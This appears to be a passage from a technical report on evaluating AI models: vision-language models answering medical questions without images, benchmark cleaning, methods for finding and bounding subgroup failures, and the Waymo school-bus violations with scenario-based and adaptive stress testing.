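These tests used the companies' programming interfaces. In the consumer chat apps, the models acknowledged missing images more often, but much of this difference disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Medical software might add such a line automatically even if the upload had failed. A hospital has to test its own application by making an upload fail, because a good result in a chat app may not apply to it.

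The test also needs several prompt wordings. *Hearsay* (2026) examined newer commercial models. Without an image, Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time when the prompt contained the term "skin mole", but always refused when it contained "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to the exact word. In one condition, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with text acknowledging that the image was missing, but the separate diagnosis field still contained a disease name. Software that reads only that field would pass on the diagnosis without the warning.

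Even a perfect refusal rate can depend on the prompt's format. Hao and Floresca tested MedGemma on 256 black images in place of retinal photographs, with "I don't know" as the last option. The model declined to answer every time, but it never declined when they moved that option to the beginning or middle of the list.

An upload can also succeed but deliver the wrong patient's image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, paired each question with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Ten base models failed to report the problem in 45% to 88% of these cases. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training, which pairs every question with its correct image, so the model never has to learn how to handle a missing or mismatched one.

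Training may also give a model little reason to use the image. The average training loss of the best model that uses the image is lower than that of the best model that ignores it by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer A after seeing the question Q, with or without the image V. If the wording allows a model to predict a yes-or-no answer with 90% certainty, using the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.33 in natural-log units. If the answer is a coin toss given the wording, the reduction can reach 0.69.

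Ahmed and colleagues then trained the models to decline unsuitable images. This lowered the failure rate to between 2.9% and 18.1%, and most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind. But the models also refused some valid images, and one model's false refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four random seeds. Developers therefore have to measure false refusals on the exact trained version they will deploy.

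A separate check can also block an answer before it reaches the user. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Aya-Vision-32B described calcifications near a kidney when given an unrelated image, and a detector replaced the answer with a refusal. Ordinary software checks are simpler and more reliable than a model for detecting missing files and mismatched patient identifiers.

### Training a text-only model on the test set

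Removing the image shows what today's models can answer from text, but another model might learn patterns that they missed. Brown, Yang and colleagues therefore propose that benchmark designers train a text-only model on the test questions themselves before publishing them. The procedure is a form of cross-validation:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train the text-only model on the questions and answers from four parts.
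3. Score it on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until every question has a score.

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the right answer. A high score means someone could probably exploit the question without the image. The designers also score the same model before training it on the other test questions, which separates the effect of that training from what the model could already do.

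On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of indoor spaces, training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. One reason is that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, the score barely changed, from 34.2 to 33.6, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images, probably mostly from general knowledge. Balancing the answers would help with VSI-Bench but do little for MMMU.

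A designer can rewrite the exploitable questions or remove them. Even random removal changes the scores, so Brown, Yang and colleagues compared their selection with it. They used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. For a video model trained on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. An automated version widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7.

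### What cleaning leaves in

Asadi and colleagues use a method called B-Clean to clean a benchmark for a particular group of models. It tests each model on every question without the image, then removes any question that at least one model answers correctly. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and about three quarters of two others. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

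Many of the removed questions may have been sound. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right 49% of the time, so the method would remove about half the questions even if none could be answered from the text alone. With ten models, it would remove 89%. Designers could reduce this loss by asking each question several times with the options shuffled and removing only the questions that a model keeps getting right.

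Cleaning also leaves questions that are unusually hard for the models used in the cleaning. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image, and a model that uses the image only some of the time will often repeat its wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating these accuracies as absolute or comparing them with those of other models. A model not used in the cleaning would have an advantage, because the remaining questions may include some that it alone can answer from the text.

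Later models can also make earlier cleaning inadequate. The first step in building MMMU-Pro was to remove questions that text-only language models could answer. The three newer models that Asadi and colleagues used for cleaning still answered between 45% and 50% of the remaining questions without images. Developers therefore have to repeat the check for each new model.

Text-based cleaning cannot fix some problems. Deleting the image also deletes any shortcut inside it, such as a chest drain, so a text-only model cannot detect such shortcuts. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that models sometimes answer from patterns in the wording and sometimes form an internal representation of an image that does not exist. Cleaning the questions would address only the reliance on wording. Their evidence is indirect because they treated an answer as a mirage if the model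 gave nearly the same response with and without the image, and a model that reads the image correctly can also give the answer the text suggests. They leave a causal test to future work.

A benchmark without text clues can still be a poor test of vision if the images don't contain the answers. *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise et al., 2026) balanced the answers to a large set of questions about brain scans, which reduced text-only accuracy from over 80% to 44.6%, close to the 39.5% expected by chance. On the public test questions, the best model without special training scored 47.5%, below the 49.4% it would have scored by giving the most common answer to each type of question. But two clinicians who viewed the scans scored only 46.7% and 51.1% on a sample of 100 questions. Some of the correct answers came from precise volume measurements or clinical assessments, which a person cannot recover by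 looking at a scan. Designers should therefore have clinicians answer a sample of the questions with the images before interpreting a model's low score as a failure of vision.

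## Finding and bounding failures in subgroups nobody named

Removing an image or swapping a marker tests a suspicion that someone already has. A tester without a suspicion can search a model's results for groups of cases on which it does badly, or calculate how high the error rate could be in any group above a given size, named or not. Both approaches need labelled data, and neither gives information about inputs missing from that data.

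### Accuracy on the line

A developer who has trained several models usually ships the one with the highest held-out accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gave developers a reason to expect that model to be the best in a new setting too. On most of the image benchmarks it examined, accuracy fell on the shifted data, but models that were more accurate on the original data were also more accurate on the new data. If aᵢ and bᵢ are model i's accuracies on the original and new data, the points (Φ⁻¹(aᵢ), Φ⁻¹(bᵢ)) lie close to a rising straight line. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 70% to 71%.

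Many researchers took this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. If models differed mainly in how much they relied on shortcuts, the models most accurate on the original data would tend to do worst after a shift, and the line would slope downwards.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) did find downward slopes in Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from several hospitals, and to varying extents in four of five other datasets. The paper argues that earlier studies missed them by testing too narrow a range of models. When the researchers kept only models trained for ten passes through the data, the downward slope disappeared from their plot.

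### OODSelect

Even when the line slopes upwards for the new data as a whole, it may slope downwards for part of them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for such parts with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train many different models on the original data and record each one's held-out accuracy aᵢ.
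2. Run every model on every labelled example from the new setting. Set Zᵢⱼ = 1 if model i is right about example j, and 0 otherwise.
3. Select S examples on which higher original accuracy goes with lower accuracy, as strongly as possible.
4. Check the result on models that played no part in the selection.

In the third step, sⱼ is 1 if the subset includes example j and 0 if not. Model i's accuracy on the subset is bᵢ(s) = (1/S) · Σⱼ Zᵢⱼsⱼ, and the objective is

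minimise corr(a, b(s)), subject to Σⱼ sⱼ = S,

after applying Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies. There are far too many subsets to try them all. The researchers therefore let each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1, add a penalty λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)² to keep the subset near the right size, and improve the selection in small steps. They used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose settings and 20% for the final check.

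They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The X-ray models learned from four collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. The new setting was a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. Pearson correlation measures how closely the models follow a straight line, while rank correlation depends only on their order.

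| New setting | Examples | Selected subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
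| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Smaller subsets often had stronger negative correlations, such as −0.97 for a subset of 20,000 X-rays. Random subsets nearly always kept a positive correlation. Small subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong usually had correlations near zero, so OODSelect does more than collect difficult examples.

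Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when they use rank correlations. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but the rank correlations for hospital 5 and the sketches are positive. More accurate models still tended to do better on those two subsets, and a few outlying models probably produced the negative correlations.

On the X-rays, models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest area, and on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. One category of pleural conditions appeared in 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full collection. The subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. A developer can respond by measuring accuracy separately for those diagnoses. But a seven-point difference in prevalence is not enough to describe 55,000 patients or to decide whether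 the next patient belongs to the subset.

### What a large subset means

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data" (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). The 75 percent figure is easy to misread, because the models can differ on only a few members of a large subset.

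Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 images right and model B gets 85 right. Both are right on 79 images, only A on 11, only B on 6, and neither on 4. If a tester leaves out six of the images that only A gets right, B is more accurate on the remaining 94, with 85 right to A's 84. Exactly one model is right on only 11 of those 94 images. The other 83 make the subset larger without affecting which model is more accurate.

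OODSelect has a harder task, because the reversal must also appear among models it did not use for selection. But its subsets can include many images on which nearly all models agree. So the ranking of models tends to reverse across the 55,000 X-rays as a group, but a shortcut could harm far fewer patients. A negative correlation also does not mean that the models do badly. On the tumour slides, every model did better than chance on the selected examples.

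Wrong labels could also produce a reversal. Suppose some X-rays have the wrong yes-or-no label. A model that is right about 90% of these patients will match the wrong label 10% of the time, while one that is right about 70% will match it 30% of the time and appear better. The same could happen if the new hospital defined a finding differently. Comparing the subset with the most misclassified images does not rule this out, because weaker models often match the wrong labels. A radiologist should recheck a sample of the selected images before anyone blames a shortcut.

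The subsets also depend on which models the researchers used. The reversal was weaker, though still present, when the models for selection and testing came from different architecture families. Vision-language models without task-specific training showed a correlation of +0.94 on the selected X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of robustness, because both settings may have been equally new or equally familiar to these models.

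### From clusters to hypotheses

OODSelect returns a list of examples, and people then have to work out what the examples have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues tried using language models to describe the subsets, with poor results. For example, one suggestion for the photographs of everyday objects was "x-ray or radiographic". Slice discovery methods instead look for groups that a person can describe, called slices.

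*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts with an embedding, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images have similar lists. The embedding comes from a model trained on images and text together, so a picture of a snowy road and the words "snowy road" also get similar lists. *Domino* then clusters the images by their embeddings, their true labels and the classifier's predictions, so it can separate snowy stop signs that the classifier missed from those it found. Finally, it describes each cluster with the phrases whose embeddings are closest.

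Domino was tested on photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings, in 1,235 settings where the subgroups were already known. Each setting had at least one subgroup to find, which was rare, had noisy labels or resulted from a link between the label and a misleading feature. Domino identified 36% of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name in 35% of settings. The identification score covered only the ten examples that best fitted each cluster, so it gives little information about the rest of the cluster.

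Users then have to draw the right conclusion from a cluster. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and, for each group, wrote down where the model seemed to underperform, such as "broccoli on pizza". The groups came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors.

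To check a hypothesis, the researchers collected photographs that matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on these than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino's advantage may be partly an artefact, because the researchers found the matching photographs with the same kind of image-and-text embedding that Domino uses.

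Clusters that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods favour photographs the model got wrong, so a cluster may show the broccoli on pizza that the model missed and leave out the broccoli that it found. The three students who saw each cluster all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clusters, and all three disagreed for 30%.

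### Confirming a subgroup on fresh data

A tester needs different images to confirm a hypothesis than the ones that suggested it. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of images of every kind, and a tester splits 20,000 images at random into 1,000 groups of 20. By chance, about 11 of the groups will contain six or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 30%. A method that uses the errors to form its groups will find groups with even higher apparent error rates. On new images, the error rate in all of these groups would be about 10%.

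The tester therefore has to write the description as a rule that someone can apply without seeing the model's answers, and then collect new images that fit it. Thirty images are enough to distinguish a 30% error rate from a 10% one more than 80% of the time. Finding them may take the most work. If one image in 100 fits the description and only a person can recognise it, someone has to look through about 3,000 images to find 30. Testing many hypotheses at once also requires larger samples, as it did for the subgroups of heart-risk patients.

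OODSelect's final check uses new models but the same patients, so it does not replace this step and cannot show that the pattern would appear in next month's X-rays.

Search also needs labelled examples of the failure. OODSelect had 71,433 labelled X-rays from the new setting, which a hospital considering a model is unlikely to have. If a failure affects one patient in 10,000, a test set of 5,000 patients has a 39% chance of including at least one affected patient, and one case cannot form a cluster. The tester would need 100,000 labelled patients to expect ten cases. Statistical methods can estimate how many kinds of failure a test has missed, but they cannot identify them.

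### Newer search methods

Some recent methods try to explain errors through the model's own reasoning steps. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, work with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the label from the concepts alone. Their method looks for the concepts that have the most influence on the wrong predictions. If the model gives concept i the probability cᵢ, its influence on the predicted label probabilities ŷ is

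Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) · D(ŷ with concept i absent ‖ ŷ) + cᵢ · D(ŷ with concept i present ‖ ŷ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is how much the prediction would change, on average, if someone settled whether the concept was present. CB-SLICE then clusters the errors by their scores on the most influential concepts and uses concepts to describe each cluster.

In one benchmark, a model distinguishes land birds from water birds and is known to rely on the background. CB-SLICE found a group of misclassified land birds for which the model had also wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that annotation were water birds. The background alone could not explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds shown against water.

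Konforti and colleagues compared methods on four benchmarks with known slices. In the clusters that best matched those slices, an average of 78% to 100% of CB-SLICE's top ten images belonged to the slice, depending on the benchmark and how the model was trained. Domino averaged 41% to 86% on the same models. The comparison favours CB-SLICE because its concept lists included features behind the known failures, such as the background in the bird pictures. A developer may leave out a feature they have not thought of. Developers also have to train a concept bottleneck model. A cluster made up entirely of errors does not show how often the model is right about similar cases.

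*GH-ESD* (2025) covers models that locate or outline objects in images. It generates hypotheses about failures, then uses a vision-language model to check them against particular image regions. It also introduces a benchmark in which experts annotated real failures of several such models. This should be more realistic than the artificial correlations in older benchmarks.

*FailureAtlas* (2025) tests text-to-image models by creating new inputs instead of searching a fixed dataset, which partly avoids the need for existing examples of a failure. A tester can write a prompt for any combination of objects and change one detail at a time, but each image takes time to generate and there are far too many prompts to try them all. This approach is harder to use on a medical classifier, because the tester would need realistic new X-rays and the correct diagnosis for each.

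### The worst error rate in any subgroup of a given size

A tester who cannot find the worst-served subgroup may still be able to limit how badly the model serves it. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the worst-case subpopulation risk as the highest average loss over all subgroups that make up at least a share α of the population. The tester first chooses attributes Z, such as age, race and type of ward. If μ(Z) is the average loss among people with attributes Z, the worst-case risk is

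W(α) = max E_Q[μ(Z)], over all subgroups Q with a share of at least α.

The worst subgroup consists of the people with the highest values of μ(Z), so there is no need to list the subgroups. Suppose a population has four groups:

| Group | Share of population | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 2 | 30% | 8% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 5% | 40% |

The average error rate is 2 + 2.4 + 3 + 2 = 9.4%. The worst fifth of the population consists of groups 3 and 4, with an error rate of (3 + 2)/0.20 = 25%. The worst tenth consists of group 4 and a third of group 3, with an error rate of (1 + 2)/0.10 = 30%.

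For a continuous attribute, the same quantity is easier to calculate as

W(α) = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] }.

The best η is the value of μ(Z) at the edge of the worst group. In the example, it is 20% for the worst tenth. Only group 4 exceeds this, by 20 points, so the result is 20 + (0.05 × 20)/0.10 = 30%. Finance uses the same formula, called conditional value-at-risk, to measure the average loss in an investment's worst outcomes.

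The tester can also set the highest acceptable error rate and find the smallest share of the population for which every subgroup at least that large stays within the limit. In the example, if the limit is 25%, the share is 20%, so the model meets the limit on every subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the population. If the limit is 15%, the share rises to about 49%, and the model may exceed the limit on subgroups that include almost half of the population. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness. A smaller share is better because the limit then holds for smaller subgroups too.

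These guarantees cover only subgroups defined by Z. Group 1 has an error rate of 4%, but all of its errors could come from a tenth of its members, whose error rate would then be 40%. If Z included the attribute that distinguishes that tenth, the worst tenth of the population would have an error rate of 40% instead of 30%. If Z included every input and the correct answer, the worst tenth would contain every case the model got wrong and have an error rate of 94%, which only restates the average error rate. Z should therefore include the attributes that could plausibly matter in the intended use.

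Li and colleagues illustrate the choice of α with a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more between groups defined by age and race together than between groups defined by either alone. To cover patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set α to the share of the smallest such group, which was 5%.

The tester can't observe μ(Z), only whether the model was right about each person, so they train a second model to predict the loss from Z and select the people with the highest predicted losses. Averaging these predictions would carry the second model's mistakes into the result, so Li and colleagues add a correction based on actual losses. The corrected estimate is essentially the average actual loss of the people selected. This approach avoids the hard search for the worst subgroup that a simple rule can describe. But if the second model selects the wrong people,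 the estimate will tend to be too low, so a low estimate is reassuring only if the second model is accurate.

### Choosing what may change

The worst subgroup may differ from the whole population in ways that are irrelevant to the tester's question. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) lets the tester choose which variables may shift and which must stay fixed. One example is a diagnostic model at a hospital where doctors order a particular blood test less often but treat the same kinds of patients.

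When all the inputs of a real diagnostic model could shift, the worst-case group had a very different age distribution from the original patients, so the result mixed a change in medical practice with a change in the population. When only test orders could shift, the age distribution stayed the same.

The method divides the variables into three sets. The distribution of Z, such as age and medical history, stays fixed. W, such as whether a doctor ordered the test, may change for patients with the same Z. V contains everything else, including the diagnosis. The data then have the distribution

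P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z),

and only the middle factor changes. The method selects the worst share α of patients within each value of Z, so that Z keeps its original distribution.

For example, suppose half of the patients are young and half are old, and doctors order the test for 80% of each group.

| Patients | Error rate with the test | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 5% | 20% |
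| Old | 10% | 30% |

The average error rate is 11%. If everything may shift, the worst half of the patients has an error rate of 16%, but 80% of that half are old. With age fixed, the worst half of each age group has an average error rate of 14.5%. Of these patients, 60% have had the test, so 14.5% is also the predicted error rate at a hospital that orders the test for 60% of patients at every age. This calculation needs only the first hospital's data, while SHIFT compares results from two hospitals.

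The prediction assumes that untested patients at the new hospital resemble untested patients of the same age at the old one. If doctors at the old hospital noticed who looked ill and ordered tests for them, the new hospital's untested patients would include sicker people. Z therefore has to include the information doctors use to decide whether to order the test. Li and colleagues also argue that the method's estimator does not remove the bias it is supposed to remove and that the proof contains errors.

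### Inputs the data never contained

These methods can only change how common each kind of case is. In a subgroup that makes up a share α of the population, no kind of case can be more than 1/α times as common as in the whole population. A condition that affects 0.1% of patients can therefore affect at most 1% of the worst tenth, and a condition absent from the data stays absent from every subgroup. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that some events happen only in intensive care, so emergency department records cannot show how a model will perform there.

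Suppose a hospital tests two sepsis models, A and B, on emergency department records that include nobody on a ventilator. The models give the same answer for every patient who is not on a ventilator, but for patients who are, A is always right and B is always wrong. Every error rate, cluster and worst-case risk that the hospital calculates will be the same for both models, so any procedure that approves A will also approve B. In an intensive care unit where 40% of patients are on ventilators, B will be wrong about at least 40% of patients.

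Choosing better tests does not solve the general problem. For any model f and any finite list of test inputs, another model g could give the same answers as f on the list and wrong answers everywhere else. Choosing each input after seeing the previous answer doesn't help, because f and g give the same answer at each step, so the tester would choose the same inputs for both. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible inputs, so a million tests would leave about 99.9% of them unchecked.

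Random testing can bound the failure rate in the population that the test data came from. If a model fails on 0.1% of cases in that population, 3,000 random tests have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The bound does not apply to other populations, because a kind of case that makes up 0.01% of emergency patients could make up 10% of intensive-care patients.

Google's identically trained models had almost the same held-out accuracy but behaved differently under shifts, so less extreme versions of the problem do occur, even though nobody would deliberately train g. Ruling them out requires assuming something about how the model behaves between or beyond the tested inputs. For example, a developer might know that a risk score never falls as blood pressure falls, or that small changes to an input can change the score only slightly. For a simple model, the developer can check such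 properties directly from its formula.

Even complete knowledge of the model would not be enough, because the correct answers may also be unknown. Emergency department records cannot show whether a given pattern of vital signs means sepsis in a patient on a ventilator. A hospital that wants to use the model in intensive care therefore has to collect labelled cases there, or have clinicians justify on physiological grounds the assumption that the same signs mean the same thing in both settings. Until then, it should use the model only in the emergency department.

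## Robotaxis, school buses and the limits of scenario lists

A hospital can keep a sepsis model out of intensive care until it has data from there, but a robotaxi that works in a city during term time will meet school buses. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and in 2025 and 2026 some of them drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, so any list of situations to test should include this one. Such a list can still miss the failure, because a software update can change how the cars behave in a familiar scene, and a remote worker can give a car the wrong answer.

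### Violations in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator pulled out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), rated the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high.

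Most of the public counts come from school districts, which have cameras on their buses. Austin's district had counted 19 violations by 20 November 2025 (KSL, *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*) and 24 by mid-January (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The true total may be higher, since a district without cameras would miss most violations.

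In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision and that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. He also claimed that they do better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That could be true, but human drivers also meet far more buses, so a fair comparison needs violations per encounter for both.

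### The cause Waymo found

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had not caused this fault before the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that release, the software sometimes classified a car yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

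Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, by which time all of them had the fix. It dates the first known event with this cause to 22 September. If any of Atlanta's nine violations happened before the August release, they must have had another cause.

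### Violations after the fix

Five of Austin's first 19 violations happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates. Some of the cars involved may not have received the fix yet, but there were more violations in January, two months after Waymo finished installing it.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such incident. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus with its stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, some while the Waymo car was stopped. This failure differed from the one in the recall report because the car had requested help and received a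 wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. Most of the violations the agency had identified happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps its total count confidential. The NTSB expected its own investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, which would put the final report in early 2027.

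The fix may have helped even if most violations came after it, because the period after it was much longer. If the fleet committed 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, for example, 60% of the violations would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how many times the vehicles encountered a stopped school bus in each period. In December 2025, it asked Waymo how often each vehicle had done so.

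### What is public about the tests

Waymo wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that it released the fix after "successful validation", but gave no details of the tests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for every test, simulation and analysis related to the school-bus incidents, along with the criteria Waymo had used to judge them. The agency asked similar questions after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. In the public copy of Waymo's reply to those questions, the answers are blank, including the one about tests. None of these filings shows whether Waymo had simulated a stopped school bus with the new prediction method before the August release.

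Slightly more detail is public about one test. In a School Transportation News article reproduced by the Oregon Legislature, a school official said that Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session, for which he supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers. He said the cars committed another two or three violations afterwards. Waymo also said that it met the Austin district in December to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). These accounts do not include the results of this work.

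### Operating conditions and scenario catalogues

Developers of automated cars first declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to work. It can limit the places, weather, times of day and types of road. Testers use the domain to decide which scenes to cover, and a developer can exclude a scene it has not tested well. Austin's school district asked Waymo to make such an exclusion and halt rides while children were travelling to and from school. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused.

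Testers build a catalogue of scenarios from traffic law, crash records, recorded drives and their own analysis. They usually describe each scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "the car approaches a stopped school bus". A logical scenario lists what can vary and over what range, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

Suppose the logical scenario has three directions of approach, four road layouts, five speeds, four waiting times and three possible replies from a remote worker. These combine into 720 concrete scenarios. To save time, the tester can choose a smaller set, which may be only a few dozen, in which every pair of values from different variables occurs at least once. But this set can miss a failure that requires three particular values at once.

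Each scenario also needs a pass criterion. A simulation that ends when the car stops will miss a car that stops properly but drives on too early. The criterion should require the car to stay still until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its arm. Even hundreds of school-bus scenes would not catch this error if each one ended when the car stopped.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

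ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm from a vehicle whose parts all work as designed, a topic it calls "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed circuit. A car that stops for a bus and then drives on because it misjudged the situation fits ISO 21448 better.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas.

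| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: confirm that the car handles them | Area 2: change the design or restrict its use, then test again |
| Unknown | Area 4: no harm, but nobody has checked | Area 3: search for them so that they become known |

Developers aim to shrink the two unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can test their changes against known unsafe scenarios, but they have to search for unknown ones, for example through long road trials, randomised simulation and monitoring after release. An unsafe scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when developers find it, and to area 1 when they fix it.

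This scheme is difficult to apply because a scenario's safety depends on the software version, as the school-bus case shows. A stopped school bus is a known scenario, but the August release created a new way to fail in it that nobody knew about until cars were on the road. Every update can move scenarios from area 1 to area 3 without anyone noticing. In the January incident, the car followed a remote worker's answer, so testing only the car's software would have left out part of the system.

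### Searching for the most likely failure

A tester can have an algorithm search for failures in a simulator instead of choosing scenarios by hand. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced a method for this, adaptive stress testing, in 2015. It looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure, because a purely adversarial search might return a freak event that will never happen.

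At each time step t, the simulator adds a disturbance xₜ, such as sensor noise or a sudden move by another driver. If sₜ is the state of the simulation, the method tries to

maximise Σₜ log P(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is highest for the likeliest path. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Run the simulation with one sequence of disturbances.
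2. Give the sequence a score that falls with every unlikely disturbance.
3. If the run ended without a failure, subtract a large penalty, which can be smaller for a near miss.
4. Use reinforcement learning, which learns from scores by trial and error, to choose the next sequence, and repeat.

For example, a car might pass a school bus because its sensors fail to detect it, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Or another driver might pass the bus (1 in 5), prompting the car to ask a remote worker (1 in 5), who answers wrongly (1 in 40). The second path has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a score of −6.9, compared with −9.2 for the first, so the search ranks it higher even though it has more steps.

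Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These events are so rare that random simulations use most of their computing time on uneventful flights. The method found more of them than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely to occur.

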